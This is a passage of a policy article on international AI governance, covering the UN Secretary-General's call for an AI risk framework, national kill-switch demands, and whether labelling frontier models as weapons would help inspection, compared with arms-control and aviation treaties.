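On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that can't afford these measures alone. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

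The proposal would give a say to countries outside the smaller groups. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never taken part in a discussion of the subject before. Their worries can differ from Europe's. Macron objected to Washington's power to switch off a model, while Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign laboratory's models in an emergency. A sales contract or a domestic law could give Barbados that power without a treaty.

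A UN framework would probably be weak at first, because the United States and China could each refuse to join. Governments could still benefit from agreeing on how to test a model or describe an incident, because they could then compare results even if they disagreed about what to do with them.

### Would a weapon label make inspection easier?

Supporters of the weapon category can point out that rival countries have let each other's inspectors monitor sensitive weapons sites. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket factory in Utah and checked what left it, while Americans did the same at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia. The inspections lasted 13 years. Either country would probably have refused them for an ordinary commercial product.

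Other agreements show that the label doesn't settle the matter.

| Agreement | Subject | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons | The IAEA, in countries without nuclear weapons |
| Missile treaty of 1987 | Intermediate-range missiles | The two rivals checked each other until 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | No inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | International inspectors, including at civilian factories |
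| Chicago Convention | Civil aviation | UN auditors review each country's safety oversight |

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because they could expose military and company secrets. AI laboratories would raise the same objection, since an inspector who understood a new training method could pass it on without copying a file.

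The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for an AI treaty. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as making medicine or pesticide, and in an amount suited to that purpose. Inspectors can therefore visit an ordinary factory without its products being classified as weapons. An AI treaty could likewise let inspectors check how a laboratory controls a model with dangerous abilities without restricting the model's harmless uses.

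Aviation shows that a technology can be inspected without being classified as a weapon. Countries generally accept each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if these meet international minimum standards, and regulators can keep out airlines from countries with poor oversight. Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Airlines accept inspection partly because they need access to foreign airports. AI companies need foreign customers, so a similar system could work for models on sale, but it would miss models that a laboratory or an army keeps for its own use.

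Putting a model on the American Munitions List could obstruct inspection, because the developer might need a licence before explaining the model's design or security to a foreign inspector. Since 2024 an exemption has let approved British and Australian organisations receive many controlled items without a licence, but a Japanese evaluator would have to wait for approval from the State Department. The department would normally refuse a licence for a Chinese inspector. The missile treaty avoided this problem because both governments had negotiated exactly what inspectors could see. A president who listed frontier models as munitions before seeking an agreement would first have to make exceptions to the new rule.
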